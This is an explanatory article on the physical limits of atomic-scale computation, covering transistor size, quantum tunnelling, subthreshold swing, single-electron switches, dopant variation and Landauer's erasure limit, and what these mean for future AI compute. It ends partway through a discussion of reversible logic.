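# Physical limits on atomic-scale computation and the ceiling on compute for AI

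## What is a switch, and how small and efficient are today's?

The laws of physics limit how small, fast and energy-efficient a computing device can be. Thermodynamics sets a minimum on the heat a computer releases when it erases information. Quantum mechanics limits how thin a barrier can be before electrons pass through it. Today's machines run into more ordinary problems, such as getting heat out of a chip and signals across it, well before they reach either limit.

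The computing used for artificial intelligence (AI) has grown partly because chips do more work per unit of energy. A physical limit on this efficiency would end that source of growth. A forecast that extends the past trend beyond the limit would overstate the computing available in later years, unless more chips, more electricity or better software made up the difference.

### Bits, barriers and transistors

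A bit is the smallest unit of information, a choice between two possibilities written as 0 and 1. A machine handles bits with switches, which are physical parts that can rest in either of two distinguishable states and whose state can be changed and read. A switch works like a ball that can sit in either of two hollows with a ridge between them. The ball represents 0 in the left hollow and 1 in the right, and a push over the ridge changes the bit. The energy the ball needs to cross the ridge corresponds to the switch's energy barrier.

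The barrier keeps the random motion of heat from flipping the bit. Particles in any warm object jostle one another with energies around kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If the barrier were that low, the jostling would flip the bit again and again. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that reliable storage takes a barrier roughly 10 to 100 times higher.

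The switch in nearly every chip today is the transistor. In Live Science's *How small can a transistor get?*, the Georgia Tech engineer Suman Datta says that one has to magnify a chip's silicon about a million times before transistors start to come into view. A transistor has a source, where electrons start, a drain, where they arrive, and a silicon channel between the two. A thin insulating layer separates the channel from another electrode, the gate. When the gate carries no voltage, the channel forms an energy barrier that very few electrons in the source can cross, and the transistor is off. A voltage on the gate lowers the barrier, electrons flow from source to drain, and the transistor is on. One electrical signal can therefore control another, which is enough to build logic circuits.

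Transistors come in two types, n-type and p-type. According to IBM Research's *What is a nanostack?*, n-type silicon contains a little of an element such as phosphorus, which contributes extra electrons, and p-type silicon contains an element such as boron, which leaves vacancies ("holes") that move through the crystal like positive charges. A high gate voltage turns an n-type transistor on and a p-type transistor off, and a low voltage does the reverse. CMOS (complementary metal–oxide–semiconductor) technology pairs the two types. Its simplest circuit is the inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. The p-type transistor links the output wire to the power supply, the n-type transistor links the same wire to ground, and a single input drives both gates. A high input connects the wire to ground, so it discharges and the output is 0. A low input connects the wire to the supply, so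 it charges and the output is 1.

Charging the wire stores ½CV² of energy, where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, the amount of charge the wire and the gates attached to it hold per volt. Present circuits then drain that charge to ground and lose most of the energy as heat. Ho and colleagues list between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules for one switching of a CMOS logic gate (a small circuit such as an inverter, not the gate of a single transistor). Even the low end is about 24,000 times kT.

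Transistors also waste energy while they are off, because a few electrons always get across. Ho and colleagues cite reports of a leakage current near 10 nanoamperes per transistor, which at a supply of 0.65 volts means 6.5 billionths of a watt. Across the 80 billion transistors of the H100, a data-centre chip for AI that Nvidia announced in 2022, this would total 520 watts, which they reckon is roughly the design power of the whole chip. The H100's average leakage must be much lower, because the same power budget has to cover its useful work. A 2014 measurement that they also cite put leakage below 2% of a processor's energy. Still, the calculation shows why manufacturers have kept reshaping the transistor. The newest designs replace a solid channel with a few thin horizontal sheets of silicon, called nanosheets, and wrap the gate all the way round each sheet. According to Tom's Hardware's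 *IBM Unveils World's First 2nm Chip with Nanosheet Tech*, this "gate-all-around" design reduces leakage.

### From transistors to FLOPs

Arithmetic circuits are built from logic gates. Ho and colleagues count 368 transistors in a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers: 16 AND gates of 6 transistors each, 8 full adders of 28 and 4 half adders of 12. They lower this to 300 because designing the circuit as a whole can save some transistors. Only about a tenth of the transistors in a practical device switch at any one step, so a multiplication takes at least about 30 switchings.

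AI chips mostly do arithmetic on floating-point numbers, which are a binary form of scientific notation. A single addition or multiplication of these numbers is a FLOP. Precision depends on the number of bits in each operand, which is 16 for FP16, 8 for FP8 and 4 for FP4. Neural networks tolerate low precision well, and low-precision arithmetic takes less circuitry and energy. NVIDIA (2022) gave preliminary peak rates for the H100 of about 1,000 trillion FP16 operations per second and twice as many at FP8.

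A real chip uses far more transistors than its arithmetic requires. Ho and colleagues divided the H100's transistor count by the number of FP16 operations it completes in each cycle of its 1.83 GHz clock and got about 148,000 transistors per operation, compared with perhaps 4,800 for a plain 16-bit multiplier. The chip does other things too, but even if only a third of its transistors serve FP16 arithmetic, that is still about ten times as many as the multiplication needs. Most of the surplus is control logic and measures for speed and reliability.

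A chip's energy efficiency is measured in FLOP per joule, a figure that means little unless the precision is stated. A joule is roughly the energy needed to lift a 100-gram apple by one metre, and a watt is one joule per second. Ho and colleagues estimate that the logic for one FP16 operation uses about 150 femtojoules (1.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules). That would allow nearly 7 trillion operations per joule if chips didn't also use energy for other things, above all moving data. In the historical record they review, FLOP per joule doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000 and every 2.7 years since.

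### What a node name measures

Manufacturers name each generation of chip technology, or "node", after a length such as "5 nm" or "2 nm". A nanometre (nm) is a billionth of a metre, and an angstrom is a tenth of that. According to *IBM Creates First 2nm Chip* (Cutress, 2021), names such as 90 nm and 65 nm originally matched the size of features on a flat chip. Once transistors became three-dimensional, the name became an estimate of the size of an equivalent flat transistor.

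IBM's "2 nm" research chip of 2021 has gates 12 nm long, spaced 44 nm apart. Process names are not consistent between firms either. In Cutress's table, Intel's "10 nm" process fits about 101 million transistors into a square millimetre at its densest, while TSMC's "10 nm" process fits about 53 million.

On 25 June 2026, IBM announced a "0.7 nm" or "7 angstrom" technology, taking node names below one nanometre (IBM, 2026). It uses a transistor design that IBM calls the nanostack. IBM acknowledged that node names now refer to a generation of manufacturing, not an exact dimension. IBM Research was less careful in *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip*, which described the nodes as 0.7 nm "wide" and compared them with a red blood cell, then explained further down that 7 angstroms does not correspond to the width of the chip's metal wires.

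The actual parts are much larger. Jacobs, in *IBM unveils sub-1-nanometer chip architecture that stacks 100 billion transistors*, describes the basic unit as two transistors, one bonded on top of the other, each with three nanosheets about 5 nm thick and about 9 nm apart. Engadget's *IBM says it has created the world's first sub-1 nanometer chip* (2026) adds that each sheet is 15 rows of silicon atoms thick. The sheets in the 2021 "2 nm" chip were also 5 nm thick, with 5 nm between them, so the sheets in the "0.7 nm" chip are no thinner and the gaps between them are larger.

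The change is in how the transistors are arranged. An ordinary chip sets n-type and p-type transistors side by side, and IBM Research describes a basic limit on how close together the two types can be. The nanostack puts one type above the other in a staggered pattern, like bricks, and supplies power from the back of the wafer while signals travel on the front. Stacking also lets engineers choose a different channel material for each type. The connecting wires repeat every 16 to 18 nm.

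IBM reports that its inverters, the two-transistor circuits described above, switched as expected. *NanoStack Transistor Architecture for CMOS 7A Node and Beyond* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the announcement, demonstrates that the stacked structure can be made by a process it describes as manufacturable. The headline performance figures are projections of about half the area of the 2 nm node, and either 50% more speed at the same power or 70% less power at the same speed. The speed and power gains apply at different operating points, so no single chip would deliver both (The Next Web, 2026). The count of nearly 100 billion transistors on a fingernail-sized chip is probably also a projection of how many would fit.

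IBM Research also estimates that an AI accelerator in this technology could reach 9,000 trillion operations per second, six times the 1,500 trillion of today's "popular" accelerators, and could cut a three-month training run to a couple of weeks. That estimate deserves little weight because IBM Research names neither the accelerator nor the precision, and 1,500 trillion is below the 8-bit rate that NVIDIA quoted for the H100 four years earlier.

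IBM says production could begin in as little as five years. Engadget considers that optimistic, since the Japanese manufacturer Rapidus aims to make IBM's 2021 technology at scale only in the second half of 2027. IBM Research lists work still to do, including a bonding layer that conducts heat better and design software that can handle stacked transistors. HotHardware's *IBM Just Shattered Moore's Law With Sub-1 Nanometer Chips* describes a long history in the industry, and at IBM in particular, of announcing technologies that later proved hard or uneconomical to manufacture.

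### The area of a transistor today

Since node names don't indicate size, a better measure is a chip's area divided by its number of transistors. NVIDIA lists the H100 as having 80 billion transistors on 814 mm² of silicon, which works out to about 10,000 nm² per transistor, or a square about 100 nm on a side. At Datta's million-fold magnification, that square would be ten centimetres across.

Nvidia's newer Rubin chip is denser. Nvidia says it has 336 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon, and HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) reports that each piece is around 800 square millimetres. That works out to about 4,800 nm² per transistor.

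IBM (2021) claimed 50 billion transistors on a research chip the size of a fingernail, and told Cutress that this meant 150 mm², which gives 3,000 nm² per transistor. IBM's 2026 release claims 100 billion transistors on a fingernail-sized chip but does not state its area. If the area is still 150 mm², each transistor has about 1,500 nm², which fits IBM's claim of nearly twice the density of 2021.

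Fifteen rows of silicon atoms span 5 nm, so the rows are about a third of a nanometre apart. The last column of the table uses this spacing to compare these areas with atoms.

| Chip | Transistors | Silicon area | Area per transistor | Side of an equal square | Atom rows along the side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 billion | 814 mm² | about 10,000 nm² | 101 nm | about 300 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 336 billion | about 1,600 mm² | about 4,800 nm² | 69 nm | about 210 |
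| IBM "2 nm" research chip | 50 billion | 150 mm² | 3,000 nm² | 55 nm | about 165 |
| IBM nanostack | nearly 100 billion | 150 mm² (assumed) | about 1,500 nm² | 39 nm | about 115 |

The Nvidia and IBM rows are not quite comparable. Nvidia's figures are averages over whole products, including memory, wiring and external connections. IBM's resemble the peak densities that manufacturers quote for their most tightly packed circuits. Cutress notes that power and heat often limit the fastest parts of a processor to half the quoted peak density. A commercial AI chip built on IBM's technology would therefore probably have more than 1,500 nm² per transistor.

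Stacking also makes the nanostack figure look better. If every transistor shares its area of silicon with another above or below it, each pair occupies about 3,000 nm², the same as one transistor in the 2021 chip. The whole gain in density would then come from the second layer.

A patch of 1,500 nm² has room for roughly 10,000 silicon atoms in a single layer, and the H100's 10,000 nm² for somewhat under 100,000. By geometry alone, a switch the size of one atom would be about four orders of magnitude denser than the nanostack and nearly five denser than the H100, but a barrier that has to stop electrons cannot shrink nearly that far. Most of the patch is not channel. The 12 nm gate of IBM's 2021 chip spans about 36 rows of atoms and takes up little more than a quarter of the 44 nm from one gate to the next. The source, the drain, their metal contacts and the insulation between them fill the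 rest.

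## How small can a switch that blocks an electron be?

A transistor is off when the barrier in its channel keeps electrons in the source. A shorter channel means a thinner barrier, and an electron can pass through a thin barrier, or tunnel, even when it lacks the energy to climb over it. Quantum mechanics describes an electron by a wave, which fades gradually inside the barrier. If the barrier is only a few nanometres wide, some of the wave reaches the far side, and its strength there determines the chance of finding the electron there.

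### Tunnelling through a thin barrier

For a barrier with a flat top and vertical sides, a standard approximation puts the chance that an electron gets through, each time it meets the barrier, at

P ≈ exp(−2a√(2mE)/ħ)

where a is the barrier's width, E is its height above the electron's energy, m is the electron's mass and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The notation exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Because the width is in the exponent, small changes in it matter a great deal. If one electron in a million gets through a barrier, one in a thousand gets through a barrier half as wide.

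An electron in a crystal responds to a voltage as if it were heavier or lighter than in empty space, because the crystal's atoms also act on it. This apparent mass is called its effective mass. Electrons moving along a silicon channel typically have an effective mass about 0.2 times the mass of a free electron. Electrons with a smaller effective mass tunnel more easily.

The table applies the formula to a barrier of 0.3 electronvolts, a plausible height for a transistor that is switched off. An electronvolt (eV) is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt, and kT at room temperature is 0.026 eV, so this barrier is about 12 kT high. For a free electron, √(2mE)/ħ is 2.806 per nanometre. Doubling this and multiplying by 5 nm gives 28.06, and exp(−28.06) is about 6.5 × 10⁻¹³.

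| Barrier width | Chance of tunnelling, free-electron mass | Chance of tunnelling, 0.2 of that mass |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nm | 6.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 nm | 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 nm | 3.7 × 10⁻³ | 8 × 10⁻² |

Heat also carries electrons over the top of the barrier, with a probability of roughly exp(−E/kT), which is 9 × 10⁻⁶ here regardless of the barrier's width. Tunnelling exceeds this thermal leak once the barrier is thinner than about 4.6 nm for the lighter electron, or about 2.1 nm for a free electron. *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025), a review of carbon nanotube transistors, similarly reports that electrons start to tunnel directly from source to drain when the channel is shorter than 5 nm.

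Real transistors leak more than the formula predicts because their barriers are rounded humps that get thinner towards the top, and some electrons have enough energy to tunnel through the thinner part. *The future transistors* (Cao, Bu and colleagues, 2023), a review whose contributors include engineers at Intel, TSMC and IBM, reports that source-to-drain tunnelling is already large at gate lengths of 20 nm in materials with extremely light electrons, such as indium gallium arsenide. With an effective mass of 0.05 and a 0.3 eV barrier, the formula would let only one electron in 80 billion through at that length.

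### A minimum size from the uncertainty relation

Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues (2003), in *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling*, asked how small an electron switch could be if engineers could use any structure and any material. In their model, a single electron sits in one of two wells separated by a barrier, like a ball in one of two hollows. A transistor fits this model, with the source and drain as the wells and the channel as the barrier.

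Heat sets the lowest barrier that could hold a bit. It carries the electron across a barrier of height E with probability exp(−E/kT). When this probability reaches one half, the electron's position no longer shows which well it started in. Setting exp(−E/kT) = ½ gives E = kT ln 2, which is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.018 eV, at room temperature. This equals the Landauer limit, the least heat released when one bit is erased.

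The width comes from Heisenberg's uncertainty relation, which says that the more narrowly an electron's position is confined, the wider the spread of its momentum must be. The product of the two spreads can't be much smaller than ħ. An electron with kinetic energy E has momentum √(2mE). If that is also the largest spread of momentum available, the smallest region that can confine the electron is

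x = ħ/√(2mE)

A free electron has a mass of 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ kg, so at E = kT ln 2 its momentum is 7.2 × 10⁻²⁶ kg·m/s and x is 1.5 nm.

Under a similar relation between energy and time, a system needs a time of at least about ħ/E to make a change involving energy E. Dividing 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ by 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ gives 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, or about 0.04 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). One cycle of the H100's 1.83 GHz clock lasts about 15,000 times as long.

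A square 1.5 nm on a side covers just over 2 nm², about 1/700 of the area per transistor in IBM's nanostack. Zhirnov and colleagues noted that the 9 nm gate the industry's 2001 roadmap expected for 2016 is only six times as long as 1.5 nm. They also calculated that switches packed this tightly and run this fast would release 5 to 10 megawatts of heat per square centimetre, far more than any known cooling method can remove.

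However, a switch of this size would not work. Putting a = ħ/√(2mE) into the tunnelling formula makes the exponent exactly −2, so the electron tunnels 13.5% of the time. Combined with the 50% chance of a thermal crossing, and allowing for the overlap, this makes the total chance of crossing about 57%. Zhirnov and colleagues recognise this problem, and find that kT ln 2 is a good estimate of the minimum switching energy when the barrier is wider than 5 nm, but that the minimum can be considerably higher below that width. For a free electron, their condition shows that bringing the total back to one half takes a barrier nearly a fifth higher than kT ln 2 at a width of 1.5 nm, 40% higher at 1 nm and more than twice as high at 0.5 nm.

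### Which assumptions carry the result

The 1.5 nm figure depends on the electron having its free mass, the barrier being as low as possible and the switch being at room temperature. It is also only rough, because this derivation uses ħ in the uncertainty relation. The strict form has ħ/2, which would halve the length.

The minimum size is inversely proportional to the square root of the particle's mass. For an electron with an effective mass of 0.2 times the free-electron mass, the minimum rises to 3.3 nm. For a hydrogen nucleus, which is about 1,836 times heavier than a free electron, it falls to 0.034 nm, a tenth of the distance between rows of atoms in silicon. The size of the atoms would therefore limit a switch that moves atoms long before tunnelling mattered. Zhirnov and colleagues conclude that any binary switch running at the lowest energy and the highest density has a critical dimension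 of about 1 nm, but this holds only for switches that move electrons. Heavier particles are slower at the same energy. A hydrogen atom with an energy of kT ln 2 travels at about 1,900 metres per second, compared with 79,000 for a free electron.

A higher barrier shortens the length ħ/√(2mE), which at 1 eV is only 0.2 nm, less than the width of most atoms. But a barrier of that width leaks 13.5% of the time at any height, since the exponent is still −2. It makes more sense to choose a tolerable leakage and calculate the width from it. If neither heat nor tunnelling may move the electron more than once in a trillion attempts, the barrier must be at least 27.6 kT high, which is 0.71 eV, to block thermal escape. To limit tunnelling at that height, it must be 3.2 nm wide for a free electron and 7.1 nm wide for an electron with an effective mass 0.2 times the free-electron mass. Raising the barrier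 to 3 eV cuts these widths to 1.6 and 3.5 nm, but the switch then uses about four times as much energy if each switching uses energy equal to the barrier height.

Cooling makes the minimum size larger. At the temperature of liquid nitrogen, 77 K, kT ln 2 is about a quarter of its room-temperature value, so the minimum size grows to 2.9 nm and the minimum switching time to 0.14 picoseconds. Zhirnov and colleagues also find that a very small switch uses more energy in total when cold, because refrigeration uses energy and the barrier needed to stop tunnelling doesn't depend on temperature.

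These calculations allow an electron switch with a barrier a few nanometres wide, but rule out one with a barrier one atom wide unless the barrier is very high or the carrier very heavy. Silicon transistors are already close to this range, but they have other problems that begin at longer lengths.

### The voltage needed to turn a transistor off

Because of heat, the electrons in a transistor's source have a spread of energies. The number with enough energy to clear a barrier falls by a factor of e for each kT of barrier height. Cutting the current tenfold requires raising the barrier by kT × ln 10, which is 0.06 eV at room temperature. One volt on the gate can raise the barrier by at most one electronvolt, so each tenfold reduction in current requires a gate voltage change of at least 60 millivolts. MIT EECS's *Nanoscale transistors could enable more efficient electronics* calls this limit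 of 60 millivolts per decade by the field's nickname, "Boltzmann tyranny".

Actual transistors need more than 60 millivolts, because the gate shares control of the barrier with its surroundings. *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* gives the formula

SS = ln(10) × (kT/e) × (1 + C_dep/C_ox)

where SS is the subthreshold swing, the voltage needed per decade, and e is here the electron's charge. C_ox is the capacitance between the gate and the channel, and C_dep is the capacitance between the channel and the silicon underneath it. Wrapping the gate all the way round the channel makes the last term small. At the 2024 International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM), Intel reported a swing below 75 millivolts per decade for a transistor with a channel one molecule thick, according to Semiconductor Digest. Better control by the gate can therefore gain at most another fifth or so.

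The limit matters because voltage largely determines a chip's energy use. A wire stores ½CV² of energy, so lowering the supply from 0.65 to 0.3 volts would cut this energy to about a fifth. But if designers also lowered the transistors' turn-on voltage by 0.3 volts, off-state leakage would rise by a factor of 100,000. Natarajan writes in *Intel Foundry is Paving the Way Towards the Trillion Transistor Chip* that current transistors operate at about 1 volt and that good performance below 0.3 volts will take new types of transistor.

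The 60-millivolt limit applies only to switches whose electrons go over a barrier. In a tunnelling transistor, electrons instead pass through a thin barrier from the source into the channel, and the source has no electrons at the high energies that cause the thermal leak. According to Cao and colleagues, a carbon nanotube device in 2004 was the first structure of this kind with a measured swing below 60 millivolts. Tunnelling transistors are slow because few electrons tunnel, so little current flows when they are on.

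Another proposal, the negative-capacitance transistor, adds a layer of ferroelectric material (one with a built-in electric polarisation that a voltage can reverse) to amplify the effect of the gate. Many groups have reported low swings with it. Cao and colleagues doubt that negative capacitance explains these results, because slow changes in the polarisation during the measurement, or charge trapped between the layers, could produce the same readings. The evidence for the tunnelling transistor is better, but no one has shown a version of either device that matches silicon in speed.

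### How short can the gate be?

The gate isn't the only electrode that affects the barrier. The drain is at a high voltage, and in a short channel its electric field reaches far enough to lower the barrier too. The distance over which the source and drain have this influence is called the natural length, λ. Cao and colleagues give it approximately as

λ = α√(T_ch × T_ox × ε_ch/ε_ox)

where T_ch and T_ox are the thicknesses of the channel and the gate insulator, and ε_ch and ε_ox are their permittivities, which measure how strongly each material responds to an electric field. The factor α gets smaller as the gate covers more sides of the channel. For good control by the gate, the channel should be at least three to five times as long as λ.

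The formula accounts well for the gate lengths that manufacturers use now. In *Electron transport in a 1.6 nm-thick double-gated (100) silicon nanosheet*, Mansoori, Cai and colleagues (2026) modelled an insulator made from 0.6 nm of silicon dioxide and 1.2 nm of hafnium oxide, which has about the same capacitance as 0.83 nm of silicon dioxide alone. A 5 nm silicon sheet with this insulator and a gate above and below (α of about 0.7) has a λ of 2.5 nm, so its channel should be at least 7.5 to 12.5 nm long. IBM's 2021 chip has 5 nm sheets and 12 nm gates. In the industry roadmap that Cao and colleagues consulted, gate lengths stop shrinking at 12 nm for high-performance chips and 14 nm for low-power ones.

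Thinner sheets permit shorter gates. The same calculation gives a minimum gate length of about 6 to 10 nm for a 3 nm sheet and about 4 to 7 nm for a 1.6 nm sheet. In 2023 Cao and colleagues thought it overoptimistic to expect silicon nanosheets to work with gates shorter than 10 nm, partly because they didn't expect sheets to get thinner than 3 nm. The following year Intel described working silicon transistors with 6 nm gates. Semiconductor Digest reports that each volt on the drain lowered the barrier by no more than 0.1 volts when the sheet was under 4 nm thick, and that thinning the sheet didn't impede the electrons until it reached 3 nm. Below 3 nm they scattered off the sheet's rough surfaces, and Intel's researchers treat that thickness as a practical limit. Intel's gates are shorter than Cao and colleagues thought feasible, but they were made in single-sheet test transistors, not in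 a manufactured chip.

At such lengths, choosing a material becomes a compromise. Light electrons move fast and carry a large current when the transistor is on, but they also tunnel more when it is off. Cao and colleagues describe simulations of transistors with 5.9 nm gates, in which an effective mass of around 0.3 times the free electron mass works best for low-power chips. The best mass increases as the gate gets shorter. High-performance chips tolerate more leakage, and the best materials for them have electrons that are light in the direction of the current and heavy across it.

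Laboratories have made much shorter gates. In 2016, Berkeley Lab announced a transistor with a 1 nm gate made from a single carbon nanotube. Its channel was molybdenum disulfide, a material that comes in sheets one molecule thick. Sujay Desai, the study's lead author, said the industry had long assumed no gate under 5 nm would work. IEEE Spectrum's *These Transistor Gates Are Just One Carbon Atom Thick* reports a later device from China whose gate was the edge of a sheet of carbon atoms, about a third of a nanometre thick. It is hard to see how a gate could be shorter than one layer of atoms.

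Neither device shows that a transistor can be that small. The field from such a tiny gate spreads sideways into the channel, so the barrier is longer than the gate. Cao and colleagues note that the source and drain in the Berkeley transistor were also about 1,000 nm apart, and they expect the same problem to be worse in a device like the Chinese one.

Shortening the gate does little for density unless the parts around it shrink too. Intel's 6 nm gates were 45 nm apart, while the 12 nm gates in IBM's 2021 chip were 44 nm apart. Tom's Hardware reports that the 2026 roadmap of imec, a Belgian chip research institute, keeps the spacing at 42 nm from the "10 angstrom" node to the "5 angstrom" node and relies on stacking for further gains. The metal contacts are hard to shrink because smaller ones have higher resistance.

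Channel width has also stopped shrinking. According to *Breaking the width-scaling limit in high-performance atomically thin 2D nanoribbon transistors* (2026), it remains at about 40 to 50 nm in the most advanced transistors because electrons scatter more off the surfaces of a narrower silicon channel. The paper's molybdenum disulfide ribbons performed better as they narrowed, down to 15 nm. Live Science describes another group's tungsten disulfide ribbons with a channel 25 nm wide.

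### Discrete energy levels in thin channels

An electron in a thin sheet can only have waves that fit between the two surfaces, much as a guitar string can only sound certain notes. Each wave that fits has its own energy, so the electron has a ladder of separate energy levels instead of a continuous range. The lowest level is approximately

E₁ = π²ħ²/(2mL²)

where L is the thickness. Halving the thickness makes this energy four times as large.

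In silicon the effect stays small until the sheet is very thin, because the effective mass across the sheet is high, about 0.91 of the free-electron mass. In a 5 nm sheet the lowest level is only 0.017 eV higher than in bulk silicon, which is less than kT. For a sheet three crystal cells thick (1.6 nm), the thinnest anyone has made, Mansoori and colleagues calculate a shift of 0.143 eV for electrons and 0.201 eV for holes. These shifts widen the band gap, the range of energies that electrons in the crystal can't have, from about 1.20 eV in bulk silicon to 1.52 eV in the sheet.

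The transistor can still switch with a wider gap, but the gap now depends on the sheet's exact thickness. In Mansoori and colleagues' figures, the lowest electron level is 0.074 eV lower in a sheet four cells thick than in the three-cell sheet. A difference of one cell, about half a nanometre, would therefore change an n-type transistor's leakage about 17-fold if all else stayed the same.

Thin sheets also slow electrons. In the same model, confinement changes the vibrations of the atoms, which then scatter electrons more than the usual calculations predict. Mansoori and colleagues left out rough surfaces and charged defects, so electrons would probably move even more slowly in a real sheet of this thickness. Intel's measurements also showed surface roughness slowing electrons in sheets thinner than 3 nm.

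### Switching with single electrons

Ho and colleagues' low estimate for the energy a logic gate uses is 10⁻¹⁶ joules per switching. With a supply of 0.65 volts, each switching then moves about 1,900 electrons. A switch that moved only one could use much less energy. The simplest design is a conducting island between two electrodes, separated from each by a thin barrier. Electrons tunnel onto the island from one electrode and off it to the other.

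Electrons repel each other, so adding one to the island takes energy. For an island with capacitance C, this charging energy is e²/2C, where e is the electron's charge. If no electron has enough energy, none can enter and the switch is off, a state called Coulomb blockade. A voltage on a nearby gate lowers the energy needed until electrons can pass through one at a time.

The charging energy has to be many times kT, or electrons will move on and off the island regardless of the gate. Smaller islands have smaller capacitance and so a larger charging energy. The sizes below are for a metal sphere embedded in silicon dioxide.

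| Diameter of island | Charging energy | In units of kT at room temperature | Chance that heat supplies it, exp(−E/kT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nm | 0.037 eV | 1.4 | 0.24 |
| 5 nm | 0.074 eV | 2.9 | 0.06 |
| 2 nm | 0.18 eV | 7 | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 nm | 0.37 eV | 14 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |

An error rate of one in a trillion would need a sphere about half a nanometre across, the size of a small molecule. Islands in actual devices would have to be even smaller, because nearby electrodes add capacitance. Cooling allows larger islands. At 4 K, the temperature of liquid helium, a 10 nm island has a charging energy of more than 100 kT.

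The barriers must also keep the electron on the island. By the uncertainty relation, an electron that stays only briefly has a poorly defined energy, and if it leaks away fast enough, the uncertainty in its energy becomes as large as the charging energy. This happens when the resistance of each barrier falls to around h/e², or 26,000 ohms, where h is Planck's constant (2π times ħ). A single-electron switch must therefore have a high resistance, and it charges an ordinary wire slowly because it delivers the wire's 1,900 electrons one by one.

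### A handful of impurity atoms

Dopants are the impurity atoms that make silicon n-type or p-type. At a concentration of 10¹⁸ atoms per cubic centimetre, a channel 12 nm long, 40 nm wide and 5 nm thick would contain 2.4 dopant atoms on average, among about 120,000 silicon atoms. The number varies at random from one transistor to the next. About one channel in eleven would have no dopant atoms, and about one in ten would have five or more. In a channel of the same width but 6 nm long and 3 nm thick, the average falls to 0.7, and nearly half the channels would have none.

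Each of these atoms carries a charge. At a distance of 5 nm in silicon, one electron's charge shifts the energy of nearby electrons by about 0.025 eV, roughly kT, which is enough to change the current through that part of the barrier by a factor of about 2.6. Two transistors from the same production line would therefore turn on at different voltages. The problem is worse for single-electron switches, because a stray charge 5 nm away in silicon dioxide shifts the energy by 0.074 eV, equal to the charging energy of a 5 nm island.

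Manufacturers now avoid most of this by leaving the channel almost free of dopants. The source and drain still need many dopants, and some drift into the channel. In Intel's test transistors with 18 nm gates, keeping the source and drain boundaries sharper raised the gate's effect on the current by 34%, according to *Intel Presents the Final Frontier of Transistor Architecture at IEDM* (Gianfagna, 2024), an article in an Intel-branded section of a trade blog. The gate's effect hardly changed in transistors with 100 nm gates, where stray dopants near the ends matter less.

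Cao and colleagues also list variations in channel thickness, insulator thickness, gate length and the grains of the metal gate. A chip has to work despite all of these. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so a defect that affects one in a billion would occur about 80 times.

Materials one molecule thick avoid some of the variation, since every part of a perfect layer has the same thickness. But they have their own doping problems. Cao and colleagues report that molecules placed on the surface to supply charge tend to be unstable, while atoms inserted between the layers stay in place better but diffuse in slowly.

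## What is the least energy that a logic operation must spend?

Erasing a bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, which is also the height of the lowest barrier that can hold a bit. This limit applies to every kind of switch. In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, Landauer (1961) argued that steps that discard information must release about kT of heat, however slowly the machine runs.

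### Why erasing a bit releases heat

Landauer considered a particle in one of two wells, the left representing 0 and the right 1. His example operation, RESTORE TO ONE, leaves the particle in the right well wherever it started. Someone who knows the starting position can do this without using any energy. If the particle is already on the right, there is nothing to do. If it is on the left, one force can push it up the barrier and an opposing force can recover that energy as it comes down the other side. But the two cases need different procedures, and a computer's circuits apply the same force whatever the data are.

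Without friction, no single force can bring the particle to rest in the right well from both starting positions. Any frictionless motion can also happen in reverse. The reversed operation would start with a particle at rest in the right well and, under the same force, end with it sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. That is impossible, because in mechanics one starting point leads to one outcome. With friction, a strong push to the right, slowly released, brings the particle to rest in the right well from either side, and its surplus energy becomes heat.

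Counting states gives the minimum amount of heat. If a system could be in any of W equally likely states, its entropy is k ln W. A bit that might hold either value has two possible states and an entropy of k ln 2. After the reset it has one possible state and an entropy of zero. The second law of thermodynamics says that total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q, so

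Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 K the Landauer limit is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. The minimum is the same for resetting a bit to 0, resetting it to 1, or writing a new value over an unknown old one. Ho and colleagues' lowest energy figure for a CMOS logic gate is about 35,000 times the limit.

If a machine could erase a bit with less than kT ln 2 of energy, it could keep turning the heat of a room into work, which the second law forbids. Imagine a box that holds a single gas particle. The machine records which half the particle is in, slides a partition into the middle and lets the particle push it across the empty half. The expansion yields kT ln 2 of work, and the particle absorbs the same amount of heat from the walls. Charles Bennett and Oliver Penrose independently saw that the machine must erase its record before the next cycle, as *High-precision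 test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, 2014) recounts. Erasing the record takes at least kT ln 2, so the cycle produces no net work.

Koski and colleagues have carried out the half of this cycle that yields work. They used two tiny metal islands joined by a tunnel barrier, at about 0.1 K, and extracted nearly kT ln 2 for each bit, according to a 2024 review, *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles*.

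Some physicists and philosophers still dispute Landauer's principle. *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing* (DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues, 2016) acknowledges objections to Landauer's assumptions and to his use of equilibrium thermodynamics, but cites several later proofs that avoid both and reach the same minimum.

### Why an AND gate erases information and a NOT gate does not

Landauer called an operation logically irreversible if its output doesn't determine its inputs. A NOT gate is reversible because its output is always the opposite of its input. It has two possible states before the operation and two after, so the counting argument sets no minimum heat. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from 00, 01 or 10. Unless the machine keeps the inputs, it has no record of which it was.

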